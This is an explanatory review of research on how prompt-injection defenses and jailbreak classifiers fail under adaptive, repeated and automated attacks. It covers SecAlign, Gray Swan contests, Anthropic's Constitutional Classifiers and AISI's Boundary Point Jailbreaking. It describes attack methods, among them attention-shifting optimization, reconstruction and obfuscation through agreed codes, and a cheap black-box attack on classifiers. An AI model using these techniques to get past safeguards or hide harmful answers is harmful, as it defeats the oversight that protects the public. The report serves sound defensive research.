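In a revised version of their Meta-SecAlign paper, Chen and colleagues accept the result, citing Nasr and colleagues and writing that their model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks". Their own tests had already given evidence of this. When they defended Llama 3.3 70B with the method, AgentDojo's static attack succeeded 1.9% of the time, while GCG succeeded 47.1% of the time on a different benchmark.

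Researchers in this field often work on both attacks and defenses. David Wagner and Nicholas Carlini broke image-classifier defenses together in 2017. Wagner later helped develop StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, and Carlini was on the team that broke them. Chawin Sitawarin helped develop StruQ before working on the search attack.

Two of Meta-SecAlign's developers have since tried to fix its main weakness. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, point out that its training judges whole answers. A model under attack often does what the user asked and then obeys the planted instruction as well, and such an answer is neither a good example nor a purely bad one. Their method grades every token z_t with

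$$A_t=\log\pi_0(z_t\mid\text{clean input},z_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(z_t\mid\text{injected input},z_{<t}),$$

where z_{<t} is the answer so far. The original model π₀ sees the same request without the injection. Training encourages tokens that this model would have been likely to write and discourages those that appear only because of the injection.

The team tested four versions of the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B. The strongest attack was *PISmith* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train a new attacking model for each defense. Its figures count a success if any of ten attempts worked, and the static column counts one if any of six fixed attacks worked.

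| Version of the model | Static attacks | Basic adaptive attack | PISmith |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defense | 99.4% | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 5.5% | 94.0% |
| Reward for whole answers | 15.0% | 2.3% | 61.2% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 0.2% | 9.0% |

The basic adaptive attack was slightly tailored to the model, since it imitated Qwen's message format, but it succeeded on Meta-SecAlign far less often than the static attacks did. A developer who stopped there could have truthfully reported a 5.5% success rate under an "adaptive" attack, even though another adaptive attack beats the same defense 94% of the time. The label "search" also covers attacks with very different results. Search attacks had little effect in *PISmith*'s tests on a small Meta-SecAlign model, but Nasr and colleagues' search broke the large version in nearly every scenario.

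Peng and colleagues think their result challenges the view that nobody can rely on the model itself to be secure. SecOPD is a big improvement, and it barely changed the model's scores on ordinary tasks. But the evidence comes from the defense's developers, and PISmith attacked only text tasks, some as harmless as adding a sentence to an answer. On AgentDojo they ran only a static attack, and SecOPD's 4.7% was hardly better than Meta-SecAlign's 5.5%. They expect that stronger attacks may break their model and don't claim to have solved prompt injection.

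Other new defenses also survived adaptive attacks in their developers' tests. *AttriGuard* reports that the kind of attack that broke MELON succeeded against its own defense 6.6% of the time on Gemini and 9.8% on Llama. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) used six adaptive attacks, and the most effective succeeded 7.5% of the time on a small Qwen model. Successful attacks on that defense took a median of 19 iterations, compared with 11 against Meta-SecAlign. These tests are much better than the original tests of most of the twelve defenses, though the developers again chose the attacks and their budgets.

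Some developers prefer to limit what a hijacked agent can do. Meta, which also developed PromptGuard, published its *Agents Rule of Two* three weeks after Nasr and colleagues released their study. The rule allows an unsupervised agent to do at most two of three things: read untrusted material, reach sensitive systems or data, and change things or communicate with the outside world. It applies until models can reliably detect and refuse injections.

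A related approach makes the agent plan its actions before it reads any outside text, so that instructions planted in the text can't add new actions. Nasr and colleagues left such defenses out because their attack could not have succeeded in most of the chosen scenarios. Their results don't apply to this kind of defense, which works only for tasks that an agent can plan in advance.

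## How long do prompt-injection defenses hold under repeated attempts?

Nasr and colleagues gave their search up to 800 queries per scenario and reported one success rate for each defense. That rate doesn't show how well a defense held after 50 queries or how it would have held after 5,000. Other researchers have run longer campaigns, repeated the same attack, or given the attacker more text to work with, and several report results at more than one budget.

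### Campaigns of up to 500 rounds

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, including a login token, in a chatbot's system prompt and had an automated attacker try to extract them. Each round had ten attacks, the longest campaigns ran for 500 rounds, and the study included more than 20,000 attacks in total. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing. The attacker played the chatbot's user and didn't hide instructions in outside material, so the attacks were closer to jailbreaks, though many people call these prompt injection too.

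Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the attacker and the defender, with its safety filters off. After every round, the attacker rewrote its best attacks and tried new methods from a list of more than 40. A program scored each answer from 0 to 1, giving 0.3 for each secret and smaller amounts for other text copied from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues counted a score of 0.9 as a successful attack, which usually meant that the answer had revealed all three secrets.

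| Defense | Round of the break | Attacks by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Screening of the user's text by fixed rules and a classifier | 39 | 390 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 | 490 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 | 840 |
| Priority levels for instructions | 247 | 2,470 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 | 2,770 |
| All five together | none in 500 | 5,000 |
| Output filter | none in 500 | 5,000 |
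| All five and the output filter | none in 500 | 5,000 |

None of these defenses broke in the first 25 rounds. In a 25-round test of the defense that places security rules at both ends of the prompt, only one of 250 attacks (0.4%) leaked anything, and it revealed only a fragment of the instructions. Over 277 rounds, 3.8% of attacks leaked something. At a constant rate of 3.8%, 250 attacks would have produced nine or ten leaks, so the attacker seems to have improved with practice.

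The scores stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped to 0.9 or more in a single round. The jump alone doesn't prove that the attacker was learning, because the secrets sit together in the prompt and an attack that extracts one will often extract them all.

The paper reports only one extended campaign for each of the five defenses that broke, which isn't enough to rank them by how long they lasted. The longest-lasting defense held at least seven times as long as the shortest-lasting one. If all five were equally strong, with the same fixed chance of breaking in every round, a gap that large would still appear about three times in four. The times would be less random if the attacker improved steadily, but one run per defense would still be too few to rank them.

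Deep and colleagues conclude that every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, but their results include an exception. With all five defenses combined and no output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, and the highest score was 0.1, too low to include a secret. At least in that campaign, several weak defenses together held much longer than any one of them alone.

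With no added defense, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all three secrets within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reveal all three in one answer. Each model attacked itself, so Claude may have been a slower attacker as well as a stronger defender.

### What the output filter checks

The output filter is ordinary code that reads each answer before the user sees it and blocks any that contain text copied from the system prompt. An attacker can't disable it with instructions in a prompt. Deep and colleagues ran three campaigns with the filter alone and three with all the defenses, and reported no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Six campaigns of 5,000 attacks would make 30,000, so one of their figures must be wrong. Even with the lower total, the rule of three would put the leak rate below 0.02% per attack.

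However, the scoring program, like the filter, looked for copied text. A reworded or encoded secret could have passed the filter, and the scoring program would have missed it, so a result of zero was almost guaranteed. Rando and colleagues warned of much the same problem with a defense that runs the test's own judge. The attacker also used the scores to choose which attacks to develop, so it had no reason to pursue disguised leaks. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both the filter and the scoring program would miss such leaks.

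The filter also works only if the developer knows exactly which text must not get out. This is realistic for a password, but the cinema's chatbot could give away a film's ending in more ways than any list of forbidden phrases could cover. When planted text makes a shopping assistant praise a kettle, there is no secret to look for. For an agent that sends email or moves money, the code would have to check actions instead of words, and the same action may be right for one user and harmful for another. Deep and colleagues also advise keeping secrets out of prompts altogether, which is simpler and applies more widely.

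### Five more tokens against SecAlign

An attacker who plants text can also vary its length. SecAlign, an earlier version of Meta-SecAlign, trains a model to follow its user's instructions rather than planted ones. In its developers' tests, GCG attacks that could add 20 optimized tokens after the planted instruction almost never worked.

Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, attacked SecAlign with full access to the weights. Language models contain many attention heads, which weight the earlier tokens when the model produces the next one. Instead of aiming straight for the target answer, as GCG does, the new attack, ASTRA, first searches for text that shifts the attention onto the planted instruction. It minimizes

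$$\sum_h w_h\Bigl(1-\sum_{j\in J}A_h(j)\Bigr),$$

where A_h(j) is the share of head h's attention that goes to token j, J is the set of tokens in the planted instruction, and w_h is larger for heads that have more influence on the target answer. The loss is zero when all the attention is on the planted instruction. GCG then takes over from that starting point.

Both attacks had 500 steps with 512 candidates each. They succeeded if the model began its answer with a particular word, which is much easier than getting an agent to do something harmful. These are the attack success rates on 40 test inputs for two models defended with SecAlign:

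| Tokens before + after the instruction | Llama 3, GCG | Llama 3, ASTRA | Mistral, GCG | Mistral, ASTRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 + 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 5 + 20 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 10 + 20 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 15 + 20 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

ASTRA's success rate on Llama 3 rose from 20% to 57.5% when the attacker got five more tokens. But those tokens went before the planted instruction, where the attacker previously couldn't write anything, and the next five added only 2.5 points. Much of the increase may therefore come from the new position rather than the extra length. Either way, the testers chose the original limit, and someone who plants text on a web page doesn't have to follow it.

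The older attack also did better with the new budget, so a developer could have found much of this weakness without inventing a new attack. But on Mistral, the new method mattered more than the budget, raising the success rate from 32.5% to 75% with the original 20 tokens.

Pandya and colleagues found that GCG's gradients hardly helped the attack. On 50 inputs, a search that picked candidates at random did about as well on average. The result of any single run depended heavily on the random starting text, so one failed run of GCG is weak evidence that a defense is robust. They recommend testing at several budgets and looking for defenses whose attack success rate rises slowly as the budget grows.

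### Half an hour of computing per attack

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defenses on agents built on two small open models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B. Their attacks needed full access to the models and defenses. For each test case, they optimized one string to add to the planted instruction, which took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

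Across 100 test cases, attacks with a string optimized against the defense succeeded more than 50% of the time for every defense. Plain attacks, which planted instructions without an optimized string, had succeeded 56% of the time on the undefended Vicuna agent and 9% on the undefended Llama agent. The Llama agent was far more vulnerable to an optimized attack with a defense than to a plain attack without one. Protect AI's filter, which Nasr and colleagues also broke, caught 61% of the plain attacks but only 1% of the optimized ones on Vicuna and 10% on Llama.

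Attacks fitted to a perplexity filter succeeded about three times as often as attacks that were not. The filter blocks text to which a language model assigns very low probability, including most strings produced by GCG. Strings optimized for an undefended agent succeeded 24% of the time on Vicuna and 22% on Llama, while strings optimized to read more naturally succeeded 76% and 61% of the time. The search for the more natural strings ran for up to 1,000 steps, twice as many as most of the study's other attacks, but a longer search that didn't optimize for naturalness would probably not have closed the gap.

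The attacks did worse on longer tasks. On 16 cases from AgentDojo, they succeeded 31% of the time against a detector and 44% against a written warning to the agent. Zhan and colleagues suspect that the attack strings were harder to optimize because the material was longer, with nearly four times as many tokens on average. The attacks therefore exceeded 50% success on only one benchmark, and 16 cases are too few for a precise estimate on AgentDojo.

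### Repeating the same attack

Repeating a prompt injection may be enough to raise its success rate, without any optimization. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published tests of prompt injection against agents in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Repeating the attacks several times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*.

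The rise is smaller than the basic formula predicts. If every attack had a 57% chance of working on each try, the chance of success within two tries would already be about 82%, so some attacks must have been much less likely to work than others.

### Public contests

Gray Swan runs contests in which anyone can attack AI agents for prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one from March and April 2025, with 22 models and 44 scenarios. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or about once in every 29 attempts. Every model failed in every scenario. Attacks planted in text for the agent to read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks written to the agent directly.

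The organizers then picked 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models. A single query broke between 20% and 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten queries broke nearly all of them on most models. Those ten queries don't include the 1.8 million attempts that produced the attacks, so the result shows only how quickly someone who already has a good collection of attacks can succeed.

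Some of the contest's successes were also dubious. In one scenario, participants had to get an agent to write in French against its instructions, and one satisfied the automated judge by having the agent repeat the word "week-end" 100 times.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a later contest that used only planted text. An attack normally succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer showed no sign of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of all attempts and 12.8% of the attacks they chose to submit for judging after seeing the agent's response.

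Attackers needed about 12 attempts per success against Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 200 against Claude Opus 4.5. They broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted, but Claude in only 13. Claude faced about 12,000 attempts, or about 320 per scenario. If every scenario had been equally hard, that many attempts would have broken Claude in about 80% of them, so its failures were concentrated in the easier scenarios. However, participants chose where to spend their time and may have neglected some of the others.

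For each model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so the attackers weren't running out of attacks that worked. But the count includes many near-copies, because Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates. For a few models, successes came faster after participants found a reusable template. One participant's template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes.

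Attackers can also develop attacks on one model and use them on another. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 on other models, and the attacks succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL never worked on Claude. CAISI also highlights this one-way pattern in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. A weaker model may therefore fall on the first try to an attack that took thousands of attempts to develop against a stronger one.

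A large number of successful attacks can also include little variety. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports on research in which training on more injection attacks made agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may repeat the same attack many times.

Gray Swan has repeated its prompt-injection contest several times in 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, a sponsor of the latest round. That round began in October with $300,000 in prizes, and Gray Swan released new scenarios each week until November 2. The round's results don't appear to be public yet.

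In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, recalls that in 2024 skilled attackers could usually jailbreak even the strongest models within about a day. He says models have become much more robust since then, but also that fewer people are now able and willing to attack them. If so, a model may last longer in a contest partly because it faces fewer skilled attackers.

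### One model at several budgets

The first contest's replay used budgets of 1, 10 and 100 queries, and Gray Swan's benchmark figures for Claude Opus 4.5 use the same three. Together with the later contest, they give an unusually full picture of one model:

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Budget | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gray Swan benchmark | 1 attempt | 4.7% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | 10 attempts | 33.6% |
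| Gray Swan benchmark | 100 attempts | 63% |
| Public contest, per attempt | about 12,000 attempts in all | 0.5% |
| Public contest, scenarios broken at least once | about 320 attempts per scenario | 35% |
| Replay of 2,679 attacks that had beaten at least one model | 1 attempt with each attack | 2.5% |

The attacks broke 33.6% of cases within 10 attempts and 63% within 100. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance of success, they would have broken 38% and 99%. The actual figure at 100 attempts is far lower because some cases are much harder to break than others. Between 10 and 100 attempts, the unbroken share fell from 66.4% to 37%. If another tenfold increase cut it in the same proportion, about 79% of cases would be broken after 1,000 attempts.

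Claude Opus 4.5's figure in the contest was 0.5%, far below the benchmark's 63%, despite more attempts per scenario. The contest's attackers usually had to hide what they had done, and many were probably beginners sending weak attempts.

Many published figures still measure only a single attempt. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public site with results for 78 model releases, shows the chance of a break within one attempt for its tests of chemical and biological misuse. In the chemical test, that chance is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These tests measure jailbreaks rather than prompt injections, but in both cases a single-attempt figure leaves the success rate over repeated attempts uncertain. If attempts are independent, the share of requests broken after 100 attempts could be anywhere from 1.4% to about 76%, depending on how much the requests differ in difficulty.

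## Did classifiers that survived thousands of hours of human testing stay unbroken?

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have faced much larger attack budgets than most of the defenses described so far. Outside testers spent thousands of hours on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but in February 2025 members of the public broke a more practical version within a week. A year later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported an automated attack that got past the classifiers on a commercial Claude model with $330 worth of queries. Breaking the classifiers still took far more than the few dozen queries per scenario that were usually enough in Nasr and colleagues' study.

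### How the classifiers work

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to stop people without scientific training from using Claude to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Making such a weapon takes many steps, and a beginner can't tell whether an answer is right, so they would need reliable, detailed answers to nearly every question along the way. The team therefore focused on universal jailbreaks, which provide such answers, and worried less about single harmful answers.

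Constitutional classifiers are named after their constitution, a written list of rules for what they should block and allow. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the work, gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. A language model that was not trained to refuse writes example requests and answers for every category on the list. Anthropic then translates and rewords these examples, rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, and adds harmless requests from contractors. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples.

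Two classifiers learn from this material. The input classifier reads the user's message. The output classifier reads Claude's answer as Claude writes it, and after every token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops there. For an answer of T tokens, training minimizes

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T})+\sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\bigl(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})\bigr),$$

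where t₁:T′ is the first T′ tokens, y is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and p is the classifier's estimate. The loss L_BCE is the usual penalty for a wrong yes-or-no prediction. L_NTP is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, and λ sets its weight. Because the sum includes every partial answer, training rewards the classifier for recognizing a harmful answer early.

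### The prototype bounty

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype in a two-month bug bounty. They invited 405 of 800 applicants and counted 183 as active, meaning each sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. The testers had ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all of them. The team estimated from usage logs that the testers spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Anthropic's usual figure of over 3,000 hours is near the bottom of that range.

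An answer passed if an automated grader judged that it contained at least half as much harmful detail as an unprotected model would give. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, but nine passed on more than six. When the team required as much detail as an unprotected model would give, no report passed on more than five questions, though the most successful tester passed on six by combining several reports.

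Testers did extract some harmful information, but Sharma and colleagues think the best reports mostly exploited flaws in the grading rather than in the classifiers. Some testers reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless, while others got very long answers that scored points because of their length.

One report seemed to contain answers to every question. The team didn't count it as a universal jailbreak because they traced it to a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Excluding it is fair in a test of the classifiers, but a real attacker would still have received the answers.

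The team also replayed a random tenth of the testers' prompts with different safeguards. About 16% succeeded on a model with no training to refuse, 14% on a model with ordinary safety training, 2% once the team added the input classifier, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The 16% figure is probably low because so many testers had changed the meaning of the questions. Safety training lowered the success rate only slightly, so nearly all the protection came from the classifiers.

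To show what this might mean for a real project, Sharma and colleagues assumed that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, which was the best tester's success rate. The chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They offer this only as an illustration, since it treats the steps as independent and equally hard. The bounty's questions varied widely in difficulty, with more than 30 reports succeeding on the easiest and only four on the hardest.

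The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which makes its record much less impressive. A safeguard that refuses so much is bound to block many attacks too, and no company could sell a chatbot that refused this often.

### Seven days in public

Sharma and colleagues then built a usable version. They expanded the list of harmless categories, reset the thresholds and based the classifiers on a smaller model. The new system's refusal rate on ordinary traffic was only 0.38 percentage points higher than that of Claude without classifiers, and it used 23.7% more compute. On 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, it cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

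Those prompts were static, so Anthropic invited the public to attack the system from February 3 to 10, 2025. The demo and the bounty tested different systems under different rules:

| | Prototype bounty | Public demo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 183 | 339 |
| Length | two months | seven days |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Questions | ten, on four kinds of weapon | eight, on chemical weapons |
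| Feedback | one retry after learning which answers had passed | an automated grader |
| Universal jailbreaks | none | one |

In the first five days, nobody got through all eight questions. On the sixth and seventh days, four participants did, and one of them used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. A second jailbreak was borderline because it needed substantial changes for some questions and had to include parts of the answer to the last one. The participants made more than 300,000 chat interactions in total. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000.

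Participants had more reason to try by the time of the four successes, which followed five days without any. Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 only on the third day. Some participants had probably also been building on partial successes since the start, so the defense may not have failed as suddenly as it appears.

The two totals don't show that the prototype was any harder to break. The demo produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If the prototype had been just as weak, the chance of finding none in 4,720 hours would have been

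$$e^{-4720/3700}\approx 28\%.$$

So luck may partly explain why testers found no universal jailbreak in the bounty. Later accounts sometimes treat the bounty and the demo as one test. For example, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions a bug bounty in which testers found one universal jailbreak, but that was the result of the demo.

Anthropic points out that two features of the demo made the attackers' work easier. Participants learned from the grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in a real product it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and patched the weaknesses. However, the demo lasted only seven days, and a real attacker could keep trying for longer.

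### The second generation

Anthropic kept testing and found two kinds of attack that got past the first generation of classifiers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) call them reconstruction and obfuscation in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A reconstruction attack splits the forbidden request into pieces and scatters them through harmless text. An obfuscation attack gets the model to answer in some kind of code. For example, if a customer and the cinema's chatbot agree that "the soup is cold" means that the hero dies, that answer will look harmless to a classifier that reads only the chatbot's answers.

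The team therefore replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the message that prompted it. This increased the compute needed for the safeguards by 50%. To reduce it, they built a two-stage system in which a small classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a better classifier.

In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe on Claude's activations. It passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier:

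$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. The final system takes 3.5% as much compute to run as the previous generation. In a month-long trial on real traffic, where it recorded its decisions without enforcing them, it flagged 0.05% of queries.

Anthropic also argues that attackers will find a model's internal activations much harder to manipulate than its answers. That may be true of attackers who can only send text, but Bailey and colleagues, who had access to the models' internals, often fooled probes completely. The argument therefore depends on keeping the weights private.

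Cunningham and colleagues had people attack each system and counted the serious vulnerabilities. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets the system to answer at least six of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Attacks that answered all eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
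| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | none |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | none |

Testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four attacks that got answers to all eight questions from the last generation, and 100 hours on the one that did so against the exchange classifier. The serious vulnerabilities in the two-stage system took an average of 33 hours each to find, and the only one in the final system took 30. These figures count only the hours that successful testers spent on their own attacks. All testers together spent about 1,736 hours on the final system.

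Whether anyone found a universal jailbreak on the final system depends on the definition. Cunningham and colleagues first define one as a jailbreak that consistently works on a majority of the questions in a domain. The attack on the final system got answers to at least six of the eight questions, which is a majority. But when they write that nobody found a universal jailbreak, they mean that no attack got answers to all eight questions at half the detail.

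Nobody in the bounty answered all eight questions on the two-stage system, but a footnote reports that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it. They needed "substantial effort and automated tools". The bounty drew 569,000 queries and offered rewards of up to $35,000, yet its participants missed jailbreaks that more skilled attackers could find. The final system's clean record is based on about a third as many queries.

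In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI says that its team found several attacks on Constitutional Classifiers, reported them and worked with Anthropic to fix them.

### What a shorter test would have found

Most developers can't run a test with hundreds of thousands of queries. The rates in the table show what a shorter one would probably have found. On the last-generation system, testers found one serious vulnerability for about every 53,000 queries. If the finds were independent, the chance that a test of 10,000 queries would find none is

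$$\left(1-\frac{13}{695{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx e^{-0.187}\approx 83\%.$$

So a developer who ran such a test would probably have reported no serious vulnerabilities in a system that had at least 13. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 160,000 queries for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At the final system's rate, the tester would need almost 600,000, three times the size of the actual test.

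The discoveries aren't independent. A tester may send thousands of failed queries while working on a single jailbreak, and a few skilled people may find most of the vulnerabilities. The formula could greatly underestimate how much ten thousand queries from one expert would reveal, and could greatly overestimate how much the same number from a hundred beginners would.

By the same arithmetic, we can conclude little from the differences between the systems. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, but testers would still have a 12% chance of finding one or none. The final system is even harder to distinguish from the two-stage system that the outside experts broke. If the two were equally weak, testers would find one vulnerability or none in the final system about 48% of the time.

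Together, the three newer systems had eight serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. At the old rate, they would have had about 19. This is better evidence that the redesign helped, although the test conditions also changed. The classifiers protected different Claude models, and for the last two systems the team replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old ones to practice on. The team also cut the rewards for attacks that answered only some of the questions. The practice questions should have made vulnerabilities easier to find, but the lower rewards may have led testers to report fewer.

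### An automated attack for $330

In February 2026, AISI published an attack that needs no human ingenuity once it is running. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) used it against the biology safeguards on two commercial models. The attack's only feedback is whether the classifier flagged each query. Most earlier automated attacks needed more information, such as probabilities or the classifier's score.

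| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Constitutional Classifiers | input classifier |
| Queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of the queries | $330 | $210 |
| Average score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score in 50 tries per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |

The scores measure the share of technical details on a checklist that appeared in answers to harmful biology questions, so they aren't attack success rates. The questions weren't used to develop the attack, and the averages exclude blank replies. With simple follow-up prompting, the average for Claude rose from 25.5% to 68%, and the best score in 50 tries rose to 80.4%.

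Anthropic confirmed the result would have met its bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak. It also knew of no earlier fully automated attack that had beaten its classifiers with so little feedback. The attack targets only the classifiers, so the researchers used a simple human-written jailbreak to get past the refusal training of Claude and GPT-5. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* says such jailbreaks are much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers.

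The automated attack didn't use an unusual number of queries. People had sent 695,000 to the last-generation classifiers and found 13 serious vulnerabilities, so the automated attack wasn't clearly more efficient per query. But it saved a lot of labor because nobody had to write the queries, and each one cost only about a twentieth of a cent.

A large number of queries wouldn't have been enough without the right method. Davies and colleagues also tried random text in the style of Best-of-N against a simple classifier they had built, and it never succeeded. Their own attack beat that classifier within about 30,000 queries.

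The $330 excludes the months Davies and colleagues spent developing the attack. They point out that Anthropic designed its classifiers to stop less skilled attackers with less time and fewer queries. A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with AISI's help. Other attackers would have less information, because AISI withheld some of the method and published neither the code nor the successful attack strings.

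AISI's accounts were also exempt from bans. On an ordinary account, the attack would trigger so many flags that the company would probably ban the user. Anthropic's final system flags 0.05% of ordinary queries, or about 330 out of 660,000. If a classifier flagged half of the attack's queries and the company banned each account after 100 flags, the attacker would need about 3,300 accounts.

Davies and colleagues doubt that a classifier that judges one exchange at a time can fully stop the attack, because the attack exploits general properties of classifiers rather than a single mistake that a developer could patch. They therefore recommend monitoring for suspicious patterns across many queries. This wouldn't make the jailbreak impossible, but it would make the search for it harder, and people disagree about whether that is enough.

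AISI probably didn't attack Anthropic's final system. It attacked the classifiers that protected Sonnet 4.5 on November 27, 2025, and Anthropic began its trial of the final system on December 1. Anthropic and OpenAI both reproduced the attack before AISI published it, and AISI says both have developed specific countermeasures.

### How much help a jailbroken model gives

Jailbreaks lower a model's performance, which could give defenders some comfort. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly without a jailbreak, but only 49% and 32.3% under two jailbreaks of the kinds that had beaten the first-generation classifiers. Guessing would score about 25%, so an attacker who used the second jailbreak would get very little expert help.

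Three months after AISI published its attack, Anthropic researchers found that this protection was disappearing. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and measured their accuracy on five sets of harmless biology and science questions. They calculated the loss as

$$\frac{\text{normal accuracy}-\text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{normal accuracy}}.$$

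The average loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 7.7% for the much more capable Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting. Many of the jailbreaks put the question in a cipher that stronger models could decode but weaker ones often couldn't, so the stronger models lost less from the same jailbreak.

An average over 28 jailbreaks includes many that today's classifiers would block. Zhu and colleagues therefore also checked which ones got past the latest deployed classifier, using 25 harmful biology prompts on three models:

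| Jailbreak | Share of prompts that got past | Loss of accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 92–100% | under 5% |
| Best prompt injection | 84% on two of the three models | 10–14% |
| Complex ciphers | 52–92% | about a third |
| Most of the others | near zero | varied |

Most of these jailbreaks involved a trade-off between getting past the classifier and getting good answers. Boundary Point Jailbreaking largely avoids this trade-off. The versions that were best at evading the classifier didn't reduce accuracy any more than the others did. In a test months after AISI's disclosure, the attack still worked against the classifier on individual exchanges, but the test couldn't measure any countermeasures that detect suspicious accounts or traffic.

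Harmless multiple-choice questions are only a stand-in for real misuse. The jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that required more reasoning, by an average of 21.8% on GPQA Diamond compared with 12.0% on a biology test that relies mostly on recall. In an early experiment, a selection of the jailbreaks cut Opus 4.6's performance on a longer agentic task by 40% on average. Someone who uses a jailbreak to get help with a long project may therefore lose more performance than the main results suggest. Even so, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this loss of capability when arguing that a model is safe to release.

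### Hours of human testing

Hours of human effort are a natural measure of a defense when people are the best attackers, and Rando and colleagues still considered people the best in 2025. Lead author Javier Rando has since joined Anthropic and announced Anvil, an automated attacker built on Claude that Anthropic uses to look for weaknesses in its own safeguards.

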